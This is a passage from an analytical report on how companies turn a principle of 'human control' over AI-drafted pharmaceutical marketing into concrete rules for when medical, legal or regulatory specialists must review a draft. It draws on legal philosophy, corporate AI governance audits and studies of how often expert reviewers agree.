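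More careful drafting helps only up to a point. Hart thought that people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but they had never asked themselves whether to give up some of it for a child in an electric toy car. Similarly, a board that adopts "human control" presumably wants accurate emails sent reasonably soon, but it has probably never considered how many days it would wait to have one adverb checked. So when the email arrives, the manager can't find the answer by reading the policy more closely, because the board hasn't yet made that decision.

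Lon Fuller thought even the undisputed cases were less certain than this. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant to cover it. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Schauer explains that Fuller used the counterexample to insist that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself.

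The drug company could run into the same trouble. Suppose it bans every email that describes the medicine as fast, and then has to send a correction saying that an earlier email called the medicine fast but the trial did not measure that. The correction repeats the banned description, but sending it serves the ban's purpose. Still, most emails containing the description will be ones the company wanted to stop, so for everyday work, Hart's picture of a clear core with a doubtful edge seems the more useful of the two.

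On Hart's account, rules work well where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the others. His crudest example is the rule against killing, which has few exceptions, all fairly easy to describe. A claim about how soon a medicine works may be such a feature when the approved text contains no such claim, because it is hard to think of a promotional email in which nobody medically qualified would need to check it. An email's overall impression is harder to cover with a rule, because the same headline, photograph and accurate figure may mislead in one arrangement and not in another. A rule that fixed the answer for every arrangement would settle future cases "in the dark", as Hart put it.

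Hart described two techniques that lawmakers use when cases vary this much. In the first, they set a broad standard, such as a safe system of work, and let a body that knows the industry write the detailed rules. A board could do the same by adopting the principle of human control and asking the MLR committee to work out what it requires. In the second, lawmakers require people to take reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards whether they did. A company that stops at "human control" is using something like the second technique, perhaps without noticing, because its marketing manager learns what the policy required only when somebody complains.

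### When it pays to decide in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules, whose content is decided before people act, from standards, whose content is decided afterwards. "Send any new claim about speed to a physician" is a rule, while "Consult a specialist where appropriate" is a standard. A rule takes more work to create because someone has to think the question through first, but a standard takes more work to use because everyone who follows it has to work out what it requires. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice when the same question comes up often.

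As an invented example, suppose a rule about speed claims takes 40 hours of staff time to write. It cuts the combined time the manager and the medical director spend settling each draft that contains such a claim from 30 minutes to 6. The rule then saves 24 minutes, or 0.4 hours, per draft, so it saves as much time as it took to write after 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 drafts. A company that makes one such email a year should probably leave the matter to judgement. A company that generates forty variants of each email, and has to settle the question separately for each variant, would pass 100 drafts with its third email.

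This calculation includes only time. A physician who considers a real draft may judge it better than the people who wrote the rule could have in advance. But without a rule, a manager may not ask the physician at all, which saves time but loses the physician's judgement.

If AI increases the number of drafts faster than the number of kinds of claim, it strengthens the case for rules about recurring claims. These rules can be short. Kaplow separates the timing of a rule from its detail, and "every AI-drafted email goes to a physician" is a very simple rule. It is overinclusive, however, because it catches emails that it has no reason to catch, such as one that repeats approved wording exactly. Rules can also be underinclusive. A rule that the manager must consult a physician whenever the word "fast" appears would catch instructions to take a tablet after an overnight fast but miss the claim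 "works from the first dose".

### When two principles conflict

Even clear principles can conflict, as safety and access to information did in the case of the missed dose. The best-known framework in medical ethics, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, the four have no ranking fixed in advance, so a doctor cannot tell from the framework alone which should give way.

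People usually respond by weighing the principles against each other in the case at hand. The manager might feel that doctors should get the email this week, and the medical director might feel that accuracy matters more. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes the philosopher Henry Richardson's complaint about the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of weighing by intuition. Neither colleague can show that the other has weighed wrongly, and a new employee who watches them argue learns little about how to handle the next email.

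A fixed ranking would remove the arbitrariness, but a strict one is impractical. In the version Furlan describes, people try to satisfy the top principle completely before they consider the next. With safety at the top, the company could hardly send any email, since some doubt about a text nearly always remains. The Advertising Association's preference for preventing harm is looser and so more workable, but it requires staff to decide how likely and how serious the harm must be.

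In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), Richardson proposed that people can make a norm more specific instead of weighing it against another. They add who should act, when, by what means and in which circumstances, until the norm settles the case. "Humans control AI-generated content" might become "If any claim about treatment effects differs from the approved text, a physician or pharmacist who did not draft the email must check that claim against the trial report before release." The manager who reads this no longer has to weigh promptness against accuracy, because someone has already done so for emails of this kind.

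Turning "human control" into a rule that a physician must check AI drafts before release involves choices. The phrase implies neither a physician nor a check before release, and another company could specify it as a monthly audit. To defend the physician rule, the company would have to point to its other commitments and to what tends to go wrong in AI drafts.

Beauchamp and Childress adopted specification in later editions of their textbook, but still used weighing to settle the conflicts that remained. Furlan defends the thesis that nobody can list all the exceptions to a moral principle, which explains why some conflicts would remain. The specified norm above soon needs an exception for urgent corrections. Then somebody asks about translations and a version that a model has simplified for nurses. The company can reasonably stop adding clauses once uncovered cases are rare, provided staff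 know whom to ask about them.

### How far agreement on principles goes

Organisations have agreed fairly easily on principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies, and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles meant and how to put them into practice.

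Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the agreement on principles hid deep disagreement. Writers on AI had borrowed their principles largely from medical ethics, but in Mittelstadt's view medicine could use such principles because it had four things that AI development lacked. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have legal duties to serve it. Their profession has developed its norms over centuries. Its methods for putting principles into practice have been tested, and it can punish members who break the rules, even by revoking their licences.

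A drug company's marketing department fits neither side of this comparison exactly. The medical reviewer is often a doctor or pharmacist, who has professional training and can be sanctioned by their profession. The marketing manager is not, yet the manager decides whether the reviewer hears about the word "fast" while the email is still a draft. The reviewer's position also differs somewhat from a hospital doctor's, because the reviewer is not treating a patient and works for a company that is trying to sell the medicine.

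Mittelstadt holds that nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle without facts about the technology, the setting and local norms, so each step from the general to the specific needs its own justification. A board that has unanimously approved "human control" has not, by doing so, approved a monthly audit, even if the head of marketing presents the audit as simply implementing the principle. According to Mittelstadt, clinicians rarely reason explicitly from high-level principles and rely more on institutional policies and earlier cases.

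Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations embedded them in their culture and enforced them. This is only indirect evidence here, because the finding is about misconduct and the manager who lets "fast" through has probably made an honest mistake. Parts of Mittelstadt's paper have also aged, since it predates the EU AI Act and AI developers faced far less law then than they do now. The paper's claim about translation doesn't depend on the meta-analysis or on how much law applied at the time.

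### What happened at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, a drug company that then had more than 76,000 employees, published principles for data and AI in November 2020. They include a commitment that humans oversee AI systems and are accountable for them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it tried to put the principles into practice and then had an outside firm audit the result. They observed online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each, some more than once.

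The company wrote a compliance document to make each of its principles more concrete, and an online playbook with guidance on building and using AI. It also set up a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advice service. Around four full-time staff coordinated the work. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, although it involved no technical tests of any AI system.

Even so, AstraZeneca was slow to put the principles into practice. It took more than six months to formulate them and another year to embed them, and during the audit some parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document. The document itself can also be too general to settle a case. One of its more concrete formulations, "human-led governance over our AI systems", would give little help to a manager deciding what to do with a doubtful email.

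Standards were uneven because AstraZeneca lets its business areas run themselves. Mökander and Floridi found that research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, tended to think of risk as risk to patients, while commercial staff typically thought of financial or contractual risk. Both groups could claim to be following a risk-based policy. The blood-pressure email would come from the commercial side, where a sincere risk assessment might focus on cost and contracts and rate the risk from a single adverb as very low.

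AstraZeneca also struggled to say what its principles covered. One manager protested that the team was "not doing any AI projects", only long-established statistical analysis. The company stopped trying to define AI for this purpose and listed examples instead. These placed an automated test that helped assign patients to trial groups in scope, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-way trade-off behind this choice, between a scope's precision, ease of use and breadth.

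The level of governance for in-scope systems depended partly on how far they made decisions without human judgement. This makes sense for a system that assigns patients, but could mislead a company about drafting tools. If a person always sends the emails a model drafts, the model makes no decisions alone, even if that person barely reads them.

Results were also hard to measure. Yes-or-no checklists risked turning the audit into box-ticking, so the auditors asked open questions about how and why people had built their systems. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that this kind of audit can verify a company's processes but cannot establish what its AI systems go on to do. They did not try to measure whether the principles changed any system's behaviour. In the email example, such an audit could confirm that a review step exists, but not whether it catches "fast".

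AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and three of the five people who wrote the second paper were its employees. That paper's team also helped guide the roll-out it describes. These ties would be a reason to doubt praise for the company, but they give less reason to doubt the reported difficulties, which reflect poorly on it. A bigger limitation is that the work dates from 2021 and concerns whole AI systems, such as tools for drug discovery, rather than individual pieces of text. It is good evidence that a well-resourced company can adopt principles and still have trouble applying them, but it can't show how often a marketing email goes wrong as a result.

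### The case for principles

A company could still have good reasons to keep its principle. A principle can cover new cases without amendment. IFPMA published its text in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, yet "human control" applies to forty AI-written variants of an email. A detailed rule written that month with fixed templates in mind might well have missed them. One principle can also serve both a laboratory and a sales office, though their daily work has little in common. Kaplow's reasoning supports leaving questions open when they seldom arise.

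Principles also assign responsibility in cases that no rule covers. IFPMA expects companies to be accountable for AI systems that third parties develop, so a company whose agency used a model to write "fast" can't excuse itself by saying it had no rule about agencies. A manager ordered to send the email by five o'clock can also object that the company promised human control and that nobody who understands the trial has looked at the text. If the company had only a list of rules, the manager's boss could reply that none of them forbids sending it.

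People may also comply with a principle mechanically, a danger that Hart's warning about settling cases in the dark already suggests. Mittelstadt reports that people often treat codes as checklists, following the letter but not the spirit. The blood-pressure email would pass a checklist that asked whether its reference was genuine, but a manager who had thought about why the company wants human control might still question the word "fast". At AstraZeneca, one employee told Mökander and Floridi that working with the AI ethics team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways", which a form seems unlikely to do.

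Principles can also guide auditors. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, where more formal standards don't exist, internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before the company deploys it.

These are substantial advantages, but each depends on someone who knows enough to interpret the principle. Someone has to decide how "human control" applies to a new kind of email. Here that is the marketing manager, who may not realise that a 12-week trial can leave the speed of the effect unknown. Purolea's staff were in a similar position when they failed to see what their AI-written documents lacked. Judgement works better than a checklist if the person judging understands the subject. Anyone who defends principles on this ground therefore has to specify who should interpret them in which cases, which means starting to write an escalation rule.

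A principle of responsibility can likewise make the company answerable without telling any employee what to do. After a complaint, the company could blame the manager for not showing the draft to a physician, or the physician for not asking to see it. An auditor checking only for "human control" would have to pass all four procedures for the email, including the one in which doctors read the word "fast" before any reviewer does. IFPMA calls its principles "a starting point" from which each member should consider how to adapt its own processes, controls and policies.

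## How do medical, legal and marketing reviewers decide that a specialist is needed?

Until a company turns a principle like IFPMA's into its own rules, its reviewers rely on the habits of their professions. Medical reviewers compare a draft with the evidence, lawyers consider what the company might be held responsible for, and marketers ask whether the message still works for its readers. Accounts of these habits come mostly from trade guidance and practitioners describing their own jobs. Researchers have measured how often experts agree about health and legal texts, but have rarely done so for promotional material.

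### Medical criteria

A medical reviewer mainly checks whether a claim goes beyond the approved label or the study behind it. Manatt expects the reviewer to confirm that the references are adequate, well-controlled clinical studies and that the results are clinically as well as statistically significant. For example, a very large trial could show a statistically significant fall in blood pressure of only 1 mmHg, which few doctors would consider important. Implied claims need the same support as explicit ones.

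The reviewer also looks for missing risks. According to *The United States Food and Drug Administration and Prescription Drug Promotion*, promotion can be false or misleading if it omits or plays down risks, overstates benefits or misrepresents data. The reviewer then considers whether a patient could act on the text, since a wrong dose is more urgent than a wrong publication date.

Suppose a US company sells a migraine tablet. In the trial, 32% of patients were pain-free two hours after a dose, compared with 14% on placebo. The approved text warns that the tablet often causes drowsiness and that patients should not drive until they know how it affects them. A model drafts this text for a patient leaflet: "In the trial, 32 in 100 people were free of pain two hours after taking the tablet, compared with 14 in 100 who took a placebo. It often causes drowsiness, so don't drive until you know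 how it affects you." A marketer can check this draft against the approved text without a doctor's help.

Now suppose the model writes: "Two hours after a dose, a third of patients were free of pain and back to their day. Some people may feel a little drowsy." This draft needs a medical reviewer. The trial may not have measured whether patients could resume normal activities. The draft also replaces "often" with the weaker "some people may" and drops the warning about driving, so a patient could take the tablet at work and then drive home.

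Reviewers seem to pay more attention to whether a statement is true than to whether patients will understand it. DeLuca, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Medical Information Services Beyond the Unsolicited Requests*, surveyed 35 US drug companies about their medical information departments, which answer questions from doctors and patients. About half of these departments helped review promotional material, and nearly all of those checked its medical accuracy. But of the 15 companies that answered a question about health literacy, only 6 said anyone checked it in promotional material for patients.

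Medical reviewers may also have to work out the criteria for themselves. In Gottlieb and Overton's small survey, only 62% of respondents said their company gave formal training in medical promotional review. Gottlieb and Overton point out that clinical expertise doesn't automatically bring the skills this work requires.

### Legal criteria

Lawyers are more concerned with who might rely on a text and what would happen if it were wrong. They consider, for example, whether it gives general information or advice about a particular person's situation. A health insurer's website might say: "Many of our plans cover physiotherapy after knee surgery. Your policy document lists the limits." If that is accurate and the insurer has approved the wording, a lawyer probably doesn't need to see it each time it appears.

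An insurer might use AI to draft this reply to a member: "Because you had knee surgery in March, your plan covers twelve more sessions this year." The reply applies the policy to one person's facts, and the member may book twelve sessions because of it. If the reply is wrong about the policy, the insurer could face a claim or a complaint. The reply also uses the member's medical information, and the answer might differ in another state. A lawyer or compliance officer should review it unless the insurer already has a reliable procedure for this kind of reply.

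Banking has similar borderline cases. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system built at the US bank Capital One. The paper's sample draft offers an account with "no monthly maintenance fees for the first six months". It is paired with a rule that requires the bank to disclose any fees and, if it waives one for a promotional period, to state when the fee will begin. A marketer might think "the first six months" is enough, since customers can work out from it when the fee begins. A lawyer would probably notice that the sentence doesn't give the amount of the fee, and would check whether the disclosures at the end do.

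Lawyers also look for confidential material and other people's intellectual property. Cory Krasnoff, the Uber lawyer quoted by Mondaq, gives the example of asking a model for an image as close as possible to an Andy Warhol. Krasnoff recommends agreeing in advance who clears what. The company is responsible for claims about its own products, while a production partner handles routine clearances such as third-party images and sound.

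What legal reviewers will approve depends partly on how much risk the company is willing to take. Andra Dallas, a lawyer at PayPal, told the same webinar that a risk the legal team accepted for a money-transfer campaign might be unacceptable for a cryptocurrency campaign. Unless someone records these decisions, a marketer who saw the money-transfer campaign could reasonably assume the same wording is safe for cryptocurrency.

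It isn't always clear which reviewer a legal question belongs to. Whittlesey (2020), in *Regulatory and Legal Roles in Promotional Review Committee Meetings*, informally asked about 30 people in the industry how the legal and regulatory roles differ, and many of the answers overlapped. Some companies avoid duplication by listing in advance which material goes to which reviewer. For instance, sales training material might go only to a lawyer, and an approved advertisement that marketing has only resized might go just to the regulatory reviewer. Whittlesey adds that the sole reviewer should still consult the other one about questions in the other's field, so that reviewer has to recognise those questions even when there is a list.

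### Marketing criteria

The marketer usually sees the draft first and decides whether a change in tone, audience or format has also changed the claim. Suppose a US company has approved this sentence for an eczema cream: "In a 12-week trial, 6 in 10 patients had clearer skin." Moving the sentence, with the same safety information, from a brochure for dermatologists to an email for the same dermatologists barely changes the claim. An AI-written social media post for patients that begins "Ready for clearer skin?" changes it considerably, because the post leaves out the odds and suggests that the cream will work for the person reading, even though it contains no false statement.

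Risk information can also get lost when the format changes. Manatt describes a manufacturer-sponsored Facebook post that mentioned only a drug's effectiveness, although the drug carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The FDA sent a warning letter. Dallas sees the same problem in finance, where a long disclosure has to fit into a short vertical video.

It is harder to judge whether the marketer knows enough to tell. One workable test is whether they can justify a change by pointing to approved text. The dermatology email passes this test. If the justification depends on what the investigators measured or how a regulator would read a phrase, the marketer should ask someone. Manatt suggests that committees agree on core claims and alternative wording in advance, which would give the marketer more approved text to cite.

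This test depends on the marketer having doubts. When the webinar's organisers asked the audience about their biggest marketing compliance challenge, the most common answer, by a clear margin, was getting marketing to involve legal early enough. This is the legal side's view, and marketers might have complained about slow lawyers instead. The result is consistent with marketers often not recognising a legal question until late in a project, although some may recognise it and prefer not to ask.

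### What practitioners say they do

According to Mondaq, Krasnoff's team at Uber keeps a list, which the business can see, of roughly eight or nine high-risk subject areas, such as regulated products and vulnerable populations. Content that touches one of them automatically gets human review, even if the marketer has no doubts about it, and other content can move faster. Marketers can apply the list by recognising what the content is about, without judging whether its claims are true.

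The approach probably suits Uber better than it would suit a drug company. Much of Uber's marketing presumably doesn't involve the listed subjects, so the list sends only a small share of drafts to a reviewer. Nearly everything a drug company promotes is a regulated product, so a list of subjects would send every email about the blood-pressure medicine to a reviewer, whatever it claimed. A drug company would need to sort drafts by the kind of change or claim they contain.

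Dallas, at PayPal, starts from the legal duties attached to the product. Content about credit, banking or cryptocurrency requires certain disclosures, whether a person or an AI tool produced it. Dallas presented this as how financial regulation works, so it would apply to other financial firms too. A marketer cannot leave out a disclosure because AI wrote the content, but the rule does not establish whether a shortened disclosure is still adequate. Dallas thinks a lawyer who knows the product thoroughly must judge that.

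Former FDA staff have given little public advice on when not to use AI in drug promotion. Jason Cober, the former FDA project manager, warns against trusting it with nuance, according to Eglovitch. When Cober asked ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate a warning letter, neither detected the FDA's underlining for emphasis. The programs may have received only plain text, in which case a file that preserved the formatting would have fixed the problem. Cober's advice is sensible, but it concerns reading the regulator's letters, so a company would have to work out for itself how it applies to drafting emails.

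All of this comes from Krasnoff and Dallas, who were describing their own teams' methods to potential clients of the legal services company Axiom. Neither gave figures on how many risky drafts their methods miss, so their accounts are weak evidence that the methods work, though they are good evidence that large companies use them.

### The blood-pressure email in front of all three

The three professions would notice different things in the line "lowers blood pressure fast in patients with hypertension".

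| Change from the approved text | Marketing | Medical | Legal and regulatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "fast" | Livelier tone | Did the trial show when the effect began? | Does it imply that rival medicines are slower? |
| Drops "mild" | Shorter sentence | Does the evidence cover severe disease? | Does the label cover these patients? |
| Drops the 8 mmHg figure and the placebo group | Detail that won't fit | Can a doctor judge the benefit? | Does the omission mislead? |

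The email looks fairly safe by the usual marketing criteria, because the audience is still doctors, the format is ordinary, and "fast" may seem to be a matter of tone. A careful manager would notice that the approved text doesn't mention speed and would ask about it, but a busier one could easily let the email through.

If the trial report shows that blood pressure fell substantially in the first three days, the medical reviewer might accept a more exact phrase, such as one giving the size of the fall and the day. If the investigators first measured blood pressure at week four, there would be no evidence for "fast". In either case, the reviewer would object that the claim does not say which patients it applies to.

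A lawyer might object even if the early results were good. Calling a medicine fast can imply that others are slower, and Manatt advises that comparative claims need solid data from head-to-head studies. The trial in this example compared the medicine only with placebo. The lawyer may also worry that a doctor will prescribe it to someone with severe hypertension because the email promised a quick effect. If the patient came to harm, the patient's lawyers could quote the email.

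So a medical reviewer's approval of "fast" would not settle the legal question, and the lawyer could not settle the medical one.

### Why reviewers disagree over the same draft

Reviewers disagree partly because each profession fears a different outcome. Medical reviewers worry about misleading a doctor or patient, lawyers about a lawsuit or an enforcement letter, and marketers about an email that nobody reads. Each fear is reasonable, but a change that reduces one risk can increase another. For example, adding the population, the effect size and the placebo comparison makes the blood-pressure email more accurate, but also longer and duller.

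The reviewers also know different things. The medical reviewer may remember that an earlier trial found no effect in the first week. The lawyer may know that a competitor complained about a similar claim last year. The marketer may know that most recipients read only the subject line and so won't see a qualification in the fourth paragraph. None of this appears in the draft, so two reviewers can disagree about a sentence even when both reason well from what they know.

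Reviewers also face different consequences. The FDA addresses its letters to companies, and Dankiewicz notes that other agencies may follow with large fines or a corporate integrity agreement, which commits the company to closer monitoring of its compliance. Lawyers and regulatory reviewers have to deal with these directly, while a marketing manager is more likely to feel the effects of a late campaign. pharmaphorum reports that the FDA sent more than 200 letters challenging drug advertising in 2025, the most in nearly 25 years. This has probably made legal and regulatory reviewers more cautious.

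Yu, Talwalkar and two colleagues found similar differences when they interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025). Participants in law and medicine worried about malpractice and professional liability when they considered using AI. In journalism and public health, a mistake made with AI at the research stage might bring only a mild reprimand. Only two of the participants worked in law and none in marketing, and the interviews were about people's own use of AI tools. The findings make it plausible that penalties affect how cautious people are, but cannot show by how much.

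FDA reviewers disagree across professional lines too. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined the published files on 174 new medicines approved between 2011 and 2015. They counted 155 disagreements, of which only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. The other 137 were between disciplines or involved the agency's leaders. These counts probably exaggerate the effect of professional background, because overruling people is part of a leader's job, and colleagues in one discipline may settle their differences before anyone records them.

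When a promotional review committee can't agree, Manatt recommends taking the matter to a senior decision-maker. This may be the right step when the dispute is about how much risk to accept, but it is a poor way to answer a factual question, such as when a medicine begins to work.

### How often experts agree

Nobody appears to have published a study in which medical, legal and marketing reviewers separately decided whether the same drafts needed a specialist. *Quality of claims, references and the presentation of risk results* provides the closest evidence on promotion. Researchers classed claims in medical journal advertisements as unambiguous, vague, emotive or non-clinical. On a sample of 90 advertisements, they agreed with a kappa of 0.74 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). They classed 137 of the 239 claims as vague. This suggests that trained people can agree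 fairly well that a claim is vague, which is easier than agreeing on whether a doctor must see it.

Lawyers also tend to agree when the question is narrow. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether a cited authority supported a statement. All three agreed on about 86% of the main group of test cases in each of two datasets, but each group had only seven cases, and the researchers had altered the citations to make them wrong.

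Reviewers agree much less often on whether a rewording has changed the meaning, which is what they must decide about an AI paraphrase. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether simplified legal sentences kept their legal meaning. Their agreement was only 26%, barely better than chance on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Five people will agree less often than two, and legal language may be unusually sensitive to small changes, but a company still shouldn't assume that two competent reviewers will agree on whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

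Reviewers also disagree when the law is unsettled. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions had applied an article of law without citing it, and agreed in 66.6% of 1,015 cases. The paper compares the pattern to Hart's distinction between clear and borderline cases. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two attorneys reviewed 447 paragraphs for a privilege that protects the US government's internal deliberations. They disagreed on 75, and in 69 of those the same attorney marked the paragraph as privileged. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials' public appearances, for which there was no settled precedent. When reviewers repeatedly disagree about one kind of document, it makes sense to write a rule for it.

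*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) found that senior lawyers agreed with each other less on contract issues than junior lawyers did, while outsourced reviewers agreed perfectly. The outsourced reviewers may have followed instructions more uniformly, but that doesn't make them more accurate. A company that judged reviewers by consistency alone could therefore prefer those who notice the fewest issues.

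The largest body of evidence concerns physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 186 physicians' judgements of whether AI health answers met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. They mostly agreed on clearly good answers and split more over borderline ones. This pattern partly follows from the method of calculation, since unanimous votes place an answer at either end of the quality scale.

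Physicians disagreed more often when the question lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when there was no marked uncertainty (13.2%). When the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. This suggests that the marketing manager should send the trial report and a description of the audience along with the question about "fast". Doing so would not eliminate disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Replacing an unusually strict physician would also do little to reduce it, since differences in general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in physicians' judgements.

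Doctors also disagree about which errors matter. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, saw AI answers with a changed passage highlighted and judged whether the change could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 of 117 changes. They agreed on 84% of the changes involving nine types of error, but on only about 13 of the other 36. These reviewers were shown each change, whereas someone reviewing a marketing email would have to find the errors first.

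*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested AI advice on hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. Eight clinicians checked 50 answers and raised nine "severe" flags on five of them. The paper reported strong agreement on the worst errors, and more than one clinician flagged four of the five answers, but with only nine flags in total, just two of the eight clinicians rated each of those four as severe. The other six may have seen a lesser problem or none. If a company had sent one of these four answers to one clinician chosen at random from the panel, the chance of a severe rating would have been one in four.

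*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit that provides the evidence closest to an escalation decision. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The paper distinguishes criteria with a definite answer, such as whether a note preserved an emergency instruction, from those like completeness, on which clinicians can reasonably differ. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *From risk classification to clinical action*, reporting limited reliability for the completeness scores two doctors gave to AI advice about diabetic feet.

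Companies could use this distinction when they ask reviewers questions. Two people can check the answer to "Does the approved text give a time at which the medicine starts to work?" They will often disagree about "Is this email balanced?", and a second opinion may help more there than a firmer instruction.

### Should AI authorship itself trigger review?

Practitioners disagree about whether a draft should go to a specialist because AI wrote it or only because of what it contains. Krasnoff says only the content should matter and calls AI "just a technological tool". An image that copies an artist's work raises the same copyright question whether a designer or a model made it. Mondaq says companies that treat AI content as an entirely new kind of risk tend to over-engineer their processes.

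Requiring specialist review whenever AI was used has practical problems. If a company drafts nearly everything with AI, nearly everything goes to a specialist. Many texts are also written partly by people and partly by AI, and the rule depends on staff admitting that they used AI. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work, so staff might admit it less often if doing so delayed their work by a week.

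The consultancy Exponent (2026) takes the opposite position, at least for technical and regulatory documents in the drug industry. Prompted by the Purolea case, it recommends that qualified experts thoroughly review all AI-generated content in such documents. Exponent's best argument is that omissions are harder to find than errors. A trigger based on the text can flag the word "fast" but may miss the lack of a placebo group, because no word signals it. Exponent sells expert advice to drug companies, so it benefits if they adopt this view, but its point about omissions is sound.

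Abhi Basu warns in pharmaphorum of "semantic drift", in which AI drafts go wrong in ways less familiar to reviewers. Human copywriters, Basu argues, drift from an approved claim in small, predictable steps that experienced reviewers recognise, while models are optimised for fluency and can change the meaning without obviously contradicting the original. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of AI and expert summaries offers some support, but those experts were not marketing copywriters, who may exaggerate more.

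Authorship also matters for reasons that a reader can't see in the text. The EU's rule on public-interest text and California's rule on clinical messages both apply only if AI was involved, so someone has to know whether it was. Another of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees pointed out that a lawyer who pastes a client's documents into a public chatbot may breach a professional duty of confidentiality, even if the resulting letter is flawless. A reviewer who sees only the letter would have no reason to ask whether a chatbot was used.

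The two positions are easier to reconcile if the company separates the first check from the decision to involve a specialist. AI authorship is a good reason for the marketing manager to compare a draft with the approved text line by line, looking for omissions as well as additions. The manager should then decide who else has to see the draft based on the differences. In the blood-pressure email, the manager needs to ask a physician about the word "fast", and would need to do so even if a copywriter had written it.

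## How is a principle turned into an escalation rule?

A company that has promised "human control" can work out what it means by starting from actual drafts. Specialists decide which drafts they would need to see, and the company writes a rule that fits their decisions. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect real drafts, including borderline ones.
2. Have specialists decide each draft separately and give reasons.
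3. Find where they differ and why.
4. Draft a rule that fits the decisions.
5. Have other people apply the rule to fresh drafts.
6. Record exceptions as precedents.
7. Revise the rule when new cases show that it is wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on drug promotion. The evidence for its steps comes from rules written for other purposes, such as classifying maths lessons or governing chatbots.

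### Choosing and deciding the cases

A company learns little from cases that everyone finds easy. According to *Botender* (2025), which describes a tool that helps online communities design chatbots, the most useful cases are often those where people's verdict conflicts with their principle or they disagree with each other. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of AI models, similarly recommends deliberately filling the first batch with edge cases. It cites an analysis in which 77% of guidelines for human evaluators had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unaddressed edge case.

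Suppose the drug company collects thirty AI drafts of its blood-pressure email. A medical reviewer and a regulatory reviewer independently decide whether a physician or pharmacist needs to check the claim. Here are six of their answers, invented for this example.

| Draft | Medical reviewer | Regulatory reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sentence, word for word | No | No |
| "lowers blood pressure fast in patients with hypertension" | Yes | Yes |
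| "works from the first dose" | Yes | Yes |
| "three-month trial" instead of "12-week trial" | No | Yes |
| 8 mmHg figure kept, placebo group left out | Yes | No |
| "mild to moderate hypertension" | Yes | No, it should come to me |

The reviewers should give reasons as well as answers. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, using a project that classified tutors' remarks in online maths lessons. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a written guide that defines each label. The researchers had six language models apply the earliest version to 6,595 remarks. They then used the remarks on which the models disagreed to compare several ways of improving the guide.

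In the most successful method, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained each choice, which took just under three hours. A model then used their answers to rewrite the guide. When the six models applied the new guide to other lessons, 64.9% of their labels matched the experts' labels, compared with 53.4% for the earliest guide and 57.8% for the one the experts had revised over six months.

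Having the experts check revisions that a model had already drafted helped much less. Accuracy was 52.0% or 53.7%, depending on how the researchers treated the entries the experts had not checked, compared with 53.1% with no expert involvement. Having the experts answer general questions about the labels worked better, with accuracy of up to 60.5%, but both experts gave this task the maximum score for mental effort, while deciding cases averaged 3.5 out of 7.

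The three hours somewhat understate the work involved, because each expert had already put about 300 hours into the wider project. Only two experts took part, and a guide that works well for language models may be less useful to people. Still, the comparison suggests that the drug company should have its medical director spend an afternoon ruling on disputed emails and explaining each decision, instead of commenting on a draft policy.

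The company could also use several models to find the disputed emails. In the tutoring project, the models' labels were less accurate where the models disagreed more, so disagreement was a fair sign of difficulty. This method would miss an email that all the models misjudged in the same way, so the thirty drafts should include some that caused trouble in the past.

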